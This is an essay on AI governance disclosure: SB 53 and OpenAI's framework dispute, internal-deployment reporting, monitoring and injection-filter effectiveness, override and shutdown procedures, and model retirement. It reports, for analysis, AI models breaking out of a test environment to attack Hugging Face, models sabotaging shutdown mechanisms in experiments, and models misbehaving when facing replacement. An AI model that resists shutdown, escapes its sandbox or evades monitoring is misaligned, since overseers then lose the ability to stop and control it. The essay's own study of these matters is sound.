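A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company must do when a model reaches that level. These requirements include safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) This requirement has no further condition, but the next column, which describes the risks that the requirements address, does mention one. According to that column, the risk that a model could get past OpenAI's own sandboxing and monitoring arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry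 out a long series of actions without human direction.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

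Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the table, because the misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from escaping control, and the table mentions that danger only alongside autonomy. But the Midas Project's reading is more natural, because anyone who looked up the requirements for a High model would have found no condition about autonomy.

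OpenAI also treated the two capabilities differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. For long-range autonomy, it acknowledged that it had no robust tests and relied on substitutes, yet it concluded that the model lacked the capability. If it had applied the same caution to both, it would probably have needed the safeguards. OpenAI said that its internal monitoring at the time, which did not run in real time, would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal risks. It therefore mattered a great deal whether a condition in one column of a table also applied to the next column.

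California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, which it describes as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law. By August, the company was preparing another version of that framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

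By then, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attack was close to the risk that the disputed line addressed, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous. In the lawsuit over the attack, the California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies.

### The incentive to promise less

The new document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes its second tier of hacking ability in almost the same words as the old High level, but it has no counterpart to the disputed line. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations", and it covers internally used models only "in some cases". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable. In February, The Midas Project could point to a specific safeguard that it thought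 was missing, but under the new framework it would have a much harder time proving that a safeguard was not "appropriate".

SB 53 gives developers a reason to write this way, because a company risks a penalty if it promises a particular safeguard and leaves it out, but risks little by promising something general. Even OpenAI's older framework may have committed it to very little. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached that conclusion in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, which appeared on the day California enacted SB 53.

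Anthropic also has two documents. It published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as what it calls its "voluntary safety policy". This was two months before the Codex dispute, so the split can't simply be a reaction to it. A reasonable defence of the split is that it lets a company set ambitious goals without making each one a legal liability. If every published goal were binding, companies might drop the ambitious ones.

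The voluntary documents can have legal consequences too. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer could break a voluntary promise without penalty, but it could violate the ban if it kept telling the public that it was keeping the promise. Readers still need to know which of the two documents a promise comes from, and few people outside the industry would think to ask.

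Legislators could respond by setting minimum contents for safety frameworks. A developer would have to state which test result triggers each capability threshold, which measure follows, how it will check that the measure works, and who can grant an exception. The developer would still choose its own safeguards, so the law would not tie it to outdated techniques. OpenAI would have had to write the autonomy condition into its framework before the release. A developer could still set a threshold that no model will reach for years, but outsiders could see that it had done so. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by requiring signatories' frameworks to meet specified criteria for managing risk.

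Another possible response is to make developers explain changes to their frameworks. SB 53 already requires them to publish a justification for any material change. But OpenAI presented its February note as a clarification of what it had always meant, and a clarification may not count as a change. The duty would work better if it also covered new interpretations, at least those a developer relies on to release a model.

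Courts could also interpret ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies. This would have helped the Midas Project with the disputed table. It would help much less with "appropriate", because the problem with that word is its breadth.

### Models used inside the company

Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to someone outside the company. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public sees only the general approach described in the developer's framework.

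Models used only inside a company can do harm before anyone outside knows about them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data used to train its successors. In July 2026, OpenAI voluntarily described a milder case. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its usual tests had missed. It paused access, then restored it after writing new tests and strengthening the safeguards.

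Charnock and colleagues count a model as internal if it helps with tasks that shape the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. They propose disclosures in four categories.

| Category | Examples | Benefit | Risk | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores; differences from public models; share of internal computing | Outsiders can judge the likely dangers and the pace of progress | Reveals strategy; may push rivals to speed up | Public: summaries, some after a delay. Auditors and regulators: details of computing and new models |
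| Usage | Tasks; time spent working unsupervised; share of changes to training that experts review | Shows where an accident could happen and how large it could be | Reveals working methods; invites criticism | Public: kinds of task. Trusted third parties: exact processes and degree of autonomy |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Gives assurance; lets experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers; embarrasses firms with weak safeguards | Public: general or redacted account. Trusted third parties and regulators: specific safeguards |
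| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; responses to worrying behaviour | Shows whether anyone is in charge and who could misuse the model | Embarrassment; may discourage firms from examining themselves | Public: summary. Trusted third parties and regulators: access and audit details |

They prefer a regular stand-alone report to a chapter in the documents that accompany a new product, because a model used only for internal research may never contribute to a particular release. That seems right, since the company may never plan to sell its most capable internal model.

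For companies that won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues prioritise four questions: which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safety measures it has, and how many changes to its training process a human expert reviews. Their full list also includes a question about how developers have stress-tested their safeguards, but it is not one of the four. A developer could therefore answer every priority question without giving any evidence that its measures work. They chose the four partly because answering them places little burden on companies. Evidence of effectiveness takes substantial resources to produce and is awkward to publish, but the stress-testing question would still be worth adding as a fifth priority.

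### The security objection

Developers have a serious reason to keep some details of their safety measures secret. A fraudster who knew exactly which tricks the lending agent's filter looks for would try a different one. A frontier model might itself exploit a published description of how it is monitored. AI safeguards are not as robust as a well-designed cipher, which stays secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

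The objection applies more to some measures than to others. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A company can usually explain the principles behind a model's training without exposing a specific weakness, but describing how its monitoring is set up would help an attacker much more.

One answer to the objection that describing safeguards helps attackers is to publish a summary and give the details to regulators and trusted outside evaluators through secure channels. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, publishing a summary of an internal report that left out details that might help attackers but included figures on effectiveness. In a deliberately difficult test, one of its monitors caught 77.8% of the user requests it should have flagged and 88.8% of the model's answers. Roughly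 three-quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms. Customers can use these figures to judge how much to rely on the monitor, while attackers learn that it sometimes fails, which any competent attacker would have assumed. Security is therefore a good reason to withhold details of how a safeguard works, but a much weaker reason to withhold figures on its effectiveness.

Secrecy can also leave gaps in safety measures undiscovered. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers have found gaps in a developer's monitoring that its own staff had missed.

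Under the tiered approach, the public can't tell whether a company left something out because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues would allow confidential reviews partly to protect companies' reputations, since companies might then be more open with reviewers. But fear of embarrassment gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards, so protecting their reputations is a poor justification for secrecy. An auditor who has read the confidential and public versions could at least check whether the public one is a fair summary.

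Regulators also have to receive the detailed version. If California is right about how little OpenAI disclosed in response to its subpoenas, the state's lawyers learned little more than the public could from news reports, even though they should have been in the inner tier.

The bank relies on the lending agent's safeguards every day and will have to answer to customers if they fail, but it doesn't fit into either tier because it is neither the public nor an auditor. The software firm can agree by contract to give the bank the test results and let a few of the bank's security staff read the rest in confidence.

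### The lending agent's safeguards entry

A cautious software firm might write this for the bank:

> Safety is our highest priority. The lending agent has multiple layers of protection, including document checks and industry-leading defences against manipulation.

At most, this tells the bank that some measures exist. A usable entry would be more specific:

> In version 3.3 of the lending agent, a separate program checks each payslip first. If it cannot find the monthly income, it sends the application to your staff. The agent cannot switch this check off. The check has run on every application from your website since 16 November 2026. It does not yet run on applications from your phone app, so the agent may still make up an income there. We plan to fix this by 31 January. In October we tested the agent on 400 applications with unreadable payslips. Without the check, it made up an income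 in 21 (5.25%). With the check, it did so in one (0.25%), though the true rate could be as high as 1.4%. We also tested 1,000 applications with readable payslips, and the check sent 30 (3%) to staff unnecessarily. A filter looks for hidden instructions in the documents of all applications. An outside security firm spent ten days trying to get past it and succeeded with 3 of 500 altered payslips. We have since changed the filter, but nobody has tested the new version yet. We do not explain here how the filter works, but your security staff and your financial supervisor can read the full description and the outside firm's report at our office.

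The bank can combine these figures with its own. Suppose a fifth of its applications come through the phone app, and unreadable payslips are as common in those as in the rest. The agent would make up an income in about 1.25% of applications with an unreadable payslip (0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 5.25%). That is five times the rate in the firm's test, and most of it comes from the applications that the check doesn't cover. An entry that gave only the test result would have been accurate but would have badly misled the bank.

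The agent handles about 9,000 small loans every three months. If four-fifths of the applications come through the website, false alarms would also send staff roughly 200 extra applications in that time, or three or four each working day. The bank can plan for that, but if nobody warned the loan officers, they might start approving these applications without checking them properly.

Applicants need much less detail. The bank could tell them that a member of staff will take over if the system can't read their payslip, but only once the check also covers the phone app. Until then, the bank may prefer to stop the agent from deciding on phone applications, which it can do only if someone there has the power to switch the agent off for those applications.

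## Stating who can override or stop a system

To stop the lending agent from deciding on applications submitted through the phone app, the bank needs someone with the authority to stop it, a control that affects only those applications, and a plan for the ones already in progress. Companies often cover all this with a single sentence, such as "a human can always intervene".

### Four kinds of override

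A person overrides an AI system by reversing, blocking or stopping what it is doing. They can reject one output, take over a task, pause the system or shut it down. A useful disclosure gives the same kinds of information about each of these actions, though the details differ.

| Override | Authority and trigger | Time | State afterwards | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting one output | Which staff may reverse a decision, and whether they see it before it takes effect or only after a complaint | From the complaint to the new decision | The agent carries on and may repeat the mistake with the next applicant | A refused applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate |
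| Taking over a task | Which staff may take over, and whether the agent hands over or someone has to notice a problem | Until the person has read enough to continue | The task is half-finished, so the person needs a record of what the agent did | Letters sent and phone calls made |
| Pausing the system | Who may halt new decisions, and which event or figure obliges them to | From the order to the last decision | Applications wait until someone with authority restarts the agent | Decisions that took effect before the pause |
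| Shutting it down | Who may cut the agent off, day or night, and which other companies have to help | Until every part has stopped | The bank has to work without the agent | Work already passed to other systems, and any records lost in the shutdown |

Ms Berger's right to have a loan officer look at her application is an override of the first kind. It suits her because she wants a loan, not to switch off the agent. But if the agent misjudges self-employed applicants in general, the bank should pause it, because reversing decisions one at a time helps only those who complain.

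Shutting an agent down is complicated because there is no single place to do it. The legal scholar Perez (2026) lists six places in *The Law of Stop*: the model, the agent's connections to other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips in those servers, and the power supply. Different companies usually control them. If the model developer stops the model, the agent's program keeps running and may still send letters the model has already written. If the software firm stops the program, the bank's mail system will still deliver any letters it has already received.

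The state of the system after a stop matters too. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because just cutting the power can cause an explosion. Similarly, suppose a bank uses a lending agent, and another of its programs treats any application unanswered after 48 hours as withdrawn. Stopping the agent on a Friday would then turn away everyone in the queue without the bank noticing.

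### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act splits responsibility for overrides between the software firm and the bank. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the firm must design the agent so that its overseers can understand its limits, reverse its outputs and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The agent must then halt in a safe state. The firm builds some of these measures into the agent and identifies others for the bank to carry out. Article 13(3)(d) requires the firm to describe both kinds of measure in the instructions for use.

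The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the bank's duties. The bank must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the market surveillance authority and either the software firm or the distributor.

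Under a special rule, banks fulfil the duty to monitor a system by complying with financial rules on internal governance. The special rule mentions only monitoring, so a bank should assume that its duty to suspend the system still applies.

These duties, which apply to credit scoring from December 2027, mostly require the two companies to inform each other and, once there is a problem, the authority. Neither company has to tell applicants who can stop the agent, and Article 13's list of required instructions does not include how long a stop takes. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Nobody at the bank saw the agent's refusal of Ms Berger, so nobody could have rejected it before it took effect.

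### What existing law leaves open

Perez argues that lawmakers have treated stopping AI systems as an engineering problem when it is mainly an institutional one. A law has to settle what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. He compared 40 laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service or make stopping possible. Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's law contain no such binding requirement.

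In the EU, private companies hold the direct power to stop an AI system. An authority can order a company to recall a system, which may include disabling it, but the company can have up to 15 working days to comply. The lending agent decides about 140 small loans each working day, so it could make another 2,100 decisions in that time. The bank's own duty to suspend the system takes effect sooner, but only if the bank finds a reason to act. Perez points out that the deployer monitors the system against the provider's instructions, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find risks. This bank re-examines decisions at random, so it has its own evidence, but a bank that waited for complaints might never find a reason to suspend.

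When several parties could stop an agent, each may expect another to do it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model developer, the company running the assistant, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, and each can blame the others.

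Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models classified under his supervision. In 972 of them (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. In 340 of those cases, someone could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority to require it (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) was missing. For agents, it was usually the technology that was missing (30 of 35 cases).

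The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because successful stops that prevent harm rarely make the news. The split between law and technology is also unreliable, because the two language models' ratings of whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60% of incidents, and Perez counted harms from deepfakes as legal gaps by convention. For disclosure, the 340 unused stops are the most interesting result, since better information might have led someone to use them.

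A line in the instructions for use may not be enough to get a loan officer to stop an AI system, as two accidents on the same escalator near Boston suggest. In February 2026, a man fell and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign worked, especially after so much news coverage of the death, but the label alone wasn't enough in February.

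### California's plans for driverless cars

California already requires driverless-car companies to explain to first responders how to stop their cars. A company must file a first responder interaction plan with its permit application, under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Under an earlier version of the rule, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, these plans were meant to instruct police, firefighters and ambulance crews on how to deal with a car in an emergency or a traffic stop. Plans must now include how to remove the car from the road, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

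California approved stricter rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Companies must update their plans every year, give first responders access to manual override systems and answer their calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). When emergency officials close off an area, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

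First responders must also be able to tell what the car is doing. An indicator in the cabin must show when the car is driving itself. In a January 2026 draft of its testing rules, the California DMV (2026) proposed that the indicator also show when the car will remain stopped. Police have good reason to want this, because in 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from an officer who had stopped it.

This is close to a complete disclosure duty. It specifies which company must disclose what, to whom and when, and a company without a plan gets no permit. The disclosure also reaches people who are neither customers nor regulators but may suddenly have to stop the machine. Such people may also have to stop AI agents. Hugging Face stopped the July attack on its servers without knowing whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI took days to trace them. An emergency number would have saved time, but only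 if the agents had carried some identification, like a car's number plate.

Instructions for stopping a system can also help people who aren't authorized to stop it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger, who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. A company should therefore publish how to reach the people who can stop its agent, but keep the stop command secret and make the agent's controls verify the identity of anyone who gives it.

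### Whether people intervene in time

Someone with the authority to override a system may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the ten practice scans but wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

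People may also stop looking for problems that the machine does not flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of certain events, while those with an aid that failed to alert them to these events noticed 59%.

People may carry on even when a clear rule requires them to stop. Pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, and they have the training and controls to do it. They do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. He also cites a study of 41 oversight policies by the legal scholar Ben Green, who concluded that such policies rely on a check that people cannot perform. That conclusion seems too strong for this bank, whose officers caught 39 of 60 planted mistakes, though that rate does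 not justify the word "always".

Speed and volume make intervention harder still. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which would take a person over 190 hours to read at one every ten seconds. The lending agent is slower, but at its average pace it makes about 255 decisions between Friday evening and Monday morning, when no staff are on duty. Staff can cancel any of these decisions if the bank holds the letters until Monday, but not if it sends them at once. Perez recommends such delays for irreversible actions when the potential harm justifies the wait. A two-day wait is tolerable for most loans, but not for someone who needs the money for an urgent repair.

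### Systems that interfere with a shutdown

The system itself may also resist being stopped. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, the worst models did this in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when the researchers moved that instruction into the model's standing instructions, which rank above a user's messages.

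These were artificial situations, and nobody knows how often models behave this way in ordinary use. A different test with realistic, harmless scenarios found resistance to shutdown in about 16% of cases. At either rate, a stop shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. A model can only produce text, and a separate program turns that text into actions. Someone who closes the program's accounts or cuts its connections can stop those actions whatever the model writes, provided the agent can't reach those controls. A disclosure should therefore specify whether the stop works from outside the agent.

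In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models ("Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", THE Journal, September 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

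Such training may well make models easier to stop, but a customer can't learn from a code of conduct who may stop a product or how quickly. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard is more helpful because it requires developers to document how to roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each change takes to reach every place the system runs.

### What an override rate means

Companies may publish an override rate, the share of an AI system's outputs that people reject, to show that their staff are in control. The bank's officers followed the agent on 2,850 of 3,000 larger loans, an override rate of 5%, but a very different bank could report the same rate.

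| | Good agent, attentive staff | Poor agent, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 150 | 600 |
| Wrong ones that officers rejected | 120 | 120 |
| Correct ones that officers rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong ones that officers followed | 30 | 480 |

To find out which of these it resembles, the lending bank needs to know how many of its officers' overrides were right and what share of the agent's mistakes the officers catch. Suppose senior officers decide the 150 overridden cases again, without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first officer's decision. They side with the first officer in 117 cases and with the agent in 33. The officers caught 39 of the 60 mistakes in the planted files, or 65%. If they catch real mistakes equally often, the agent made about 180 real mistakes (117 ÷ 0.65), of which about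 63 got past the officers.

Including the 33 good recommendations that officers wrongly rejected, 96 of the 3,000 final decisions (3.2%) were wrong. If the bank had always followed the agent, 180 (6%) would have been wrong, so human review reduced the number of errors by nearly half.

The planted mistakes were serious and may have been easier to spot than real ones. If so, more than 63 real mistakes got through. The bank can check this by having senior officers re-decide a random sample of the recommendations that their colleagues accepted. Finding 7 mistakes in a sample of 300 would suggest about 67 among all 2,850, close to the first estimate.

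A regulator that looked only at override rates would also be easy to fool. A bank could tell its officers to reject one recommendation in twenty, and they could choose cases where the decision hardly mattered. Testing officers with planted mistakes is harder to game, as long as they don't know which files contain them.

### The lending agent's override entry

A cautious bank might write this:

> A human can always intervene. Our staff remain in full control of the lending agent at all times.

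A usable entry covers each kind of override separately:

> This entry describes the lending agent as of 1 December 2026, with figures for September to November. Refused applicants can ask a loan officer to decide again. Officers reversed 36 refusals after 240 such requests, and the median wait was five days. For larger loans, an officer decides every application and can take it over from the agent at any point. Officers rejected 150 of the agent's 3,000 recommendations. Later checks suggest that 117 of these rejections were right, and that officers accepted about 63 recommendations they should have rejected. Any loan officer can pause the agent without asking a manager, either completely or for one type of application. Officers must pause it if our weekly check of 35 small-loan decisions finds six or more mistakes. New decisions stop within one minute. Unfinished applications go to staff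 with a record of what the agent has done, and none counts as refused. Only the head of risk can restart the agent, after it has passed a test on 200 old applications. We have paused it for phone-app applications until the payslip check covers them. The agent's letters go out at 18:00 on working days, and staff can cancel them until then. After that, we honour approvals even if they were mistaken. We cannot take back phone calls to employers. Our IT staff can shut the agent down by closing its access to our systems, which the agent cannot reopen. This also stops any other agents it has started. At weekends, one engineer is on call. In an unannounced test on Saturday 14 November, the shutdown took 47 minutes, and the agent made three more decisions in that time. Without the agent, our staff can decide about 60 small loans each working day, compared with the 140 or so it normally decides.

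Officers reversed 15% of the refusals that applicants challenged, but only 4% of the randomly selected decisions that staff re-examined. People are more likely to ask for a review when they have spotted a mistake, so the random check is the better guide to the agent's overall accuracy.

The bank's supervisor can also test whether six mistakes is a sensible trigger for a pause. If the agent's true error rate stays at 4%, a weekly sample of 35 will contain six or more mistakes only about once in eight years. But if the error rate jumped to 15%, the check would catch the change in just 43% of weeks, while the agent made nearly 700 decisions a week. A trigger of four mistakes would catch it in 79% of weeks, but would also cause two or three false alarms a year. Each false alarm would slow lending for about a day, so four seems the better choice.

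The entry omits the developer of the agent's model, which can stop the agent without asking the bank. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It did not fully restore access to the public one until 1 July. A bank whose lending agent ran on that model would have lost the agent for almost three weeks. The most important figure in the entry would then have been the 60 loans a day that the bank's staff can handle themselves.

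## Stating when a system will be withdrawn or retired

Anthropic restored its models within three weeks, but developers also switch models off for good, sometimes with only two months' notice. A bank whose lending depends on a model needs to know when it could be switched off. The bank's customers might also want to know what would make the bank stop using the agent.

### Four ways for a system to end

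In a scheduled retirement, a supplier replaces an old product and sets a date for switching it off. A company can also withdraw a system because it is doing harm, or an authority can order a recall. A supplier can abandon a system too, for example by going bankrupt, leaving nobody to fix it. OpenAI's shutdown of its Sora 2 video models in September 2026 resembled both retirement and abandonment. Customers got six months' notice, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which normally lists a recommended replacement, listed none.

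A date is enough to plan for a scheduled retirement. Nobody can predict the date of a harmful failure or a bankruptcy, so a useful statement about these cases has to name the condition for withdrawing the system and the person who acts when it is met.

The EU's AI Act uses two of these words in a narrower sense. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, recalling a system means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it, while withdrawing it only stops further supply. If the software firm "withdrew" the lending agent in this sense, the bank could keep using it to refuse applicants.

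### What the AI Act requires

Under the European Commission's text of Article 13(3)(e), the software firm's instructions for use must state the agent's expected lifetime, what maintenance it needs and how often. They don't have to state what would make the firm withdraw the agent. The firm can't safely promise that the agent will outlast its underlying model unless it is ready to move the agent to another model.

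According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, an authority that suspects such a danger and finds a breach of the Act must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does too little, the authority can ban or recall the system in its own country, and other member states and the Commission have three months to object.

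Both articles apply only if there is a breach. A lending agent that made slightly more mistakes every month would not be in breach until someone decided that it was no longer accurate enough, and the Act does not specify a minimum accuracy.

Records have to outlast the decisions they describe. *Article 18*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years and member states to arrange for authorities to have access if a provider goes bankrupt. But the ten years start at the system's launch, so if a system is retired after nine years, access may be guaranteed for only one more. Providers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide gives the same minimum for deployers, with special provisions for financial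 institutions. Six months is short for a lender, because many loans run for years.

### Notice periods in practice

The main developers publish retirement policies voluntarily. The table combines OpenAI's current policies and Anthropic's current *Model deprecations* page with the account of Google's policy in *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026).

| Developer | Minimum notice | What customers know before the notice |
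|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised and image models, possibly two weeks for previews. Less if safety or compliance requires it | No date |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | A tentative date before which the model will not retire, usually a year after release for recent models |
| Google | Two weeks for previews | An earliest shutdown date for generally available models, which Google may postpone |

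Promises of notice before a system is retired are less firm than they look. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for developers on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, though its policy appears to promise six. OpenAI gives no reason on its page. A thread on OpenAI's community forum calls this a shutdown "without required notice". A software firm that needs six months' notice should have that period written into its contract.

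The notice may also fail to reach the people who need it. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own service, but some cloud companies that resell its models set their own retirement dates. The bank would have to ask the software firm where the firm buys the model and require it to pass on any notice.

Kim studied how customers respond to retirement notices by examining public code changes that moved software away from retired models, mostly by replacing one model's name with another. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. For Anthropic's retirements, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% came late, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. Across the two companies' retirements, doubling the notice was associated with roughly 60–65% lower odds of a late change.

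Longer notice probably helps, but these figures may exaggerate how much. Moving away from the Assistants API meant rewriting code, so developers had more reason to plan. One OpenAI preview model had six months' notice, and 97% of changes still came late. A late change also doesn't always mean that a product broke, because reviewers classed only 40% of late changes as repairs to working products.

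Some failures were hard to notice. One program for identifying dog breeds handled the missing model by answering "Golden Retriever" every time. A lending agent that treated errors as refusals could turn people away for weeks before anyone at the bank understood why. Kim recommends sending retirement warnings to the software, since emails may go to a contractor who has left. OpenAI now publishes shutdown dates in a form that programs can check.

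### OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and many users liked its warm conversational style. OpenAI retired it in stages.

| Date | What OpenAI switched off | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, later restored | None |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT again | 15 days |
| 17 February 2026 | The developers' version that matched ChatGPT's | 91 days |
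| 23 October 2026 | The original version for developers | 184 days |
| 14 January 2027 | The last two versions for developers | 92 days |

After the first removal, users protested and OpenAI brought the model back. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" of any later removal, as the blogger Simon Willison recorded. OpenAI (2026) announced the second removal in January, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered more of what people liked about it. The retirement date for ordinary subscribers was 13 February. Business customers could use the model in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so the February date was wrong for most companies.

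Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o. The #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promise about notice in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts that used the campaign's hashtag. Of those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a relationship with it, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts about the first removal, found signs of attachment in 27%. Other users complained that they had spent months fitting the model into their work.

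These were campaigners, who posted about ten times each in Wu's sample, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary users. They do suggest that longer notice would have solved only part of the problem. Longer notice helps people who have to rebuild a working routine, but not people who think no replacement is good enough. Guidance from the US standards institute NIST lists users' "emotional entanglement" among the factors to consider before shutting a system down, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

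### What remains of a retired model

Ms Berger has until 15 January to prove that one of the bank's figures was wrong. If the lending agent ran on GPT-4o, the model would be withdrawn the day before. The bank could still keep its promise to her, which depends only on the corrected figures. But if she complained to the data protection authority in the spring, nobody could rerun her application on that model to check whether the letter gave the real reason.

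*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) concerns this kind of problem, in which a model is withdrawn before someone needs it to check an earlier result. Wu's own study will soon be an example, because Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts and OpenAI will shut that model down on 14 January too. The bank can partly protect itself by saving the results of the test runs behind each refusal letter, but it can't anticipate every question an investigator might ask.

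In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic went further than a notice period. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised a report on each retired model, including an interview in which staff ask the model about its preferences. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, models have misbehaved in tests when facing replacement, and it is uncertain whether models have interests.

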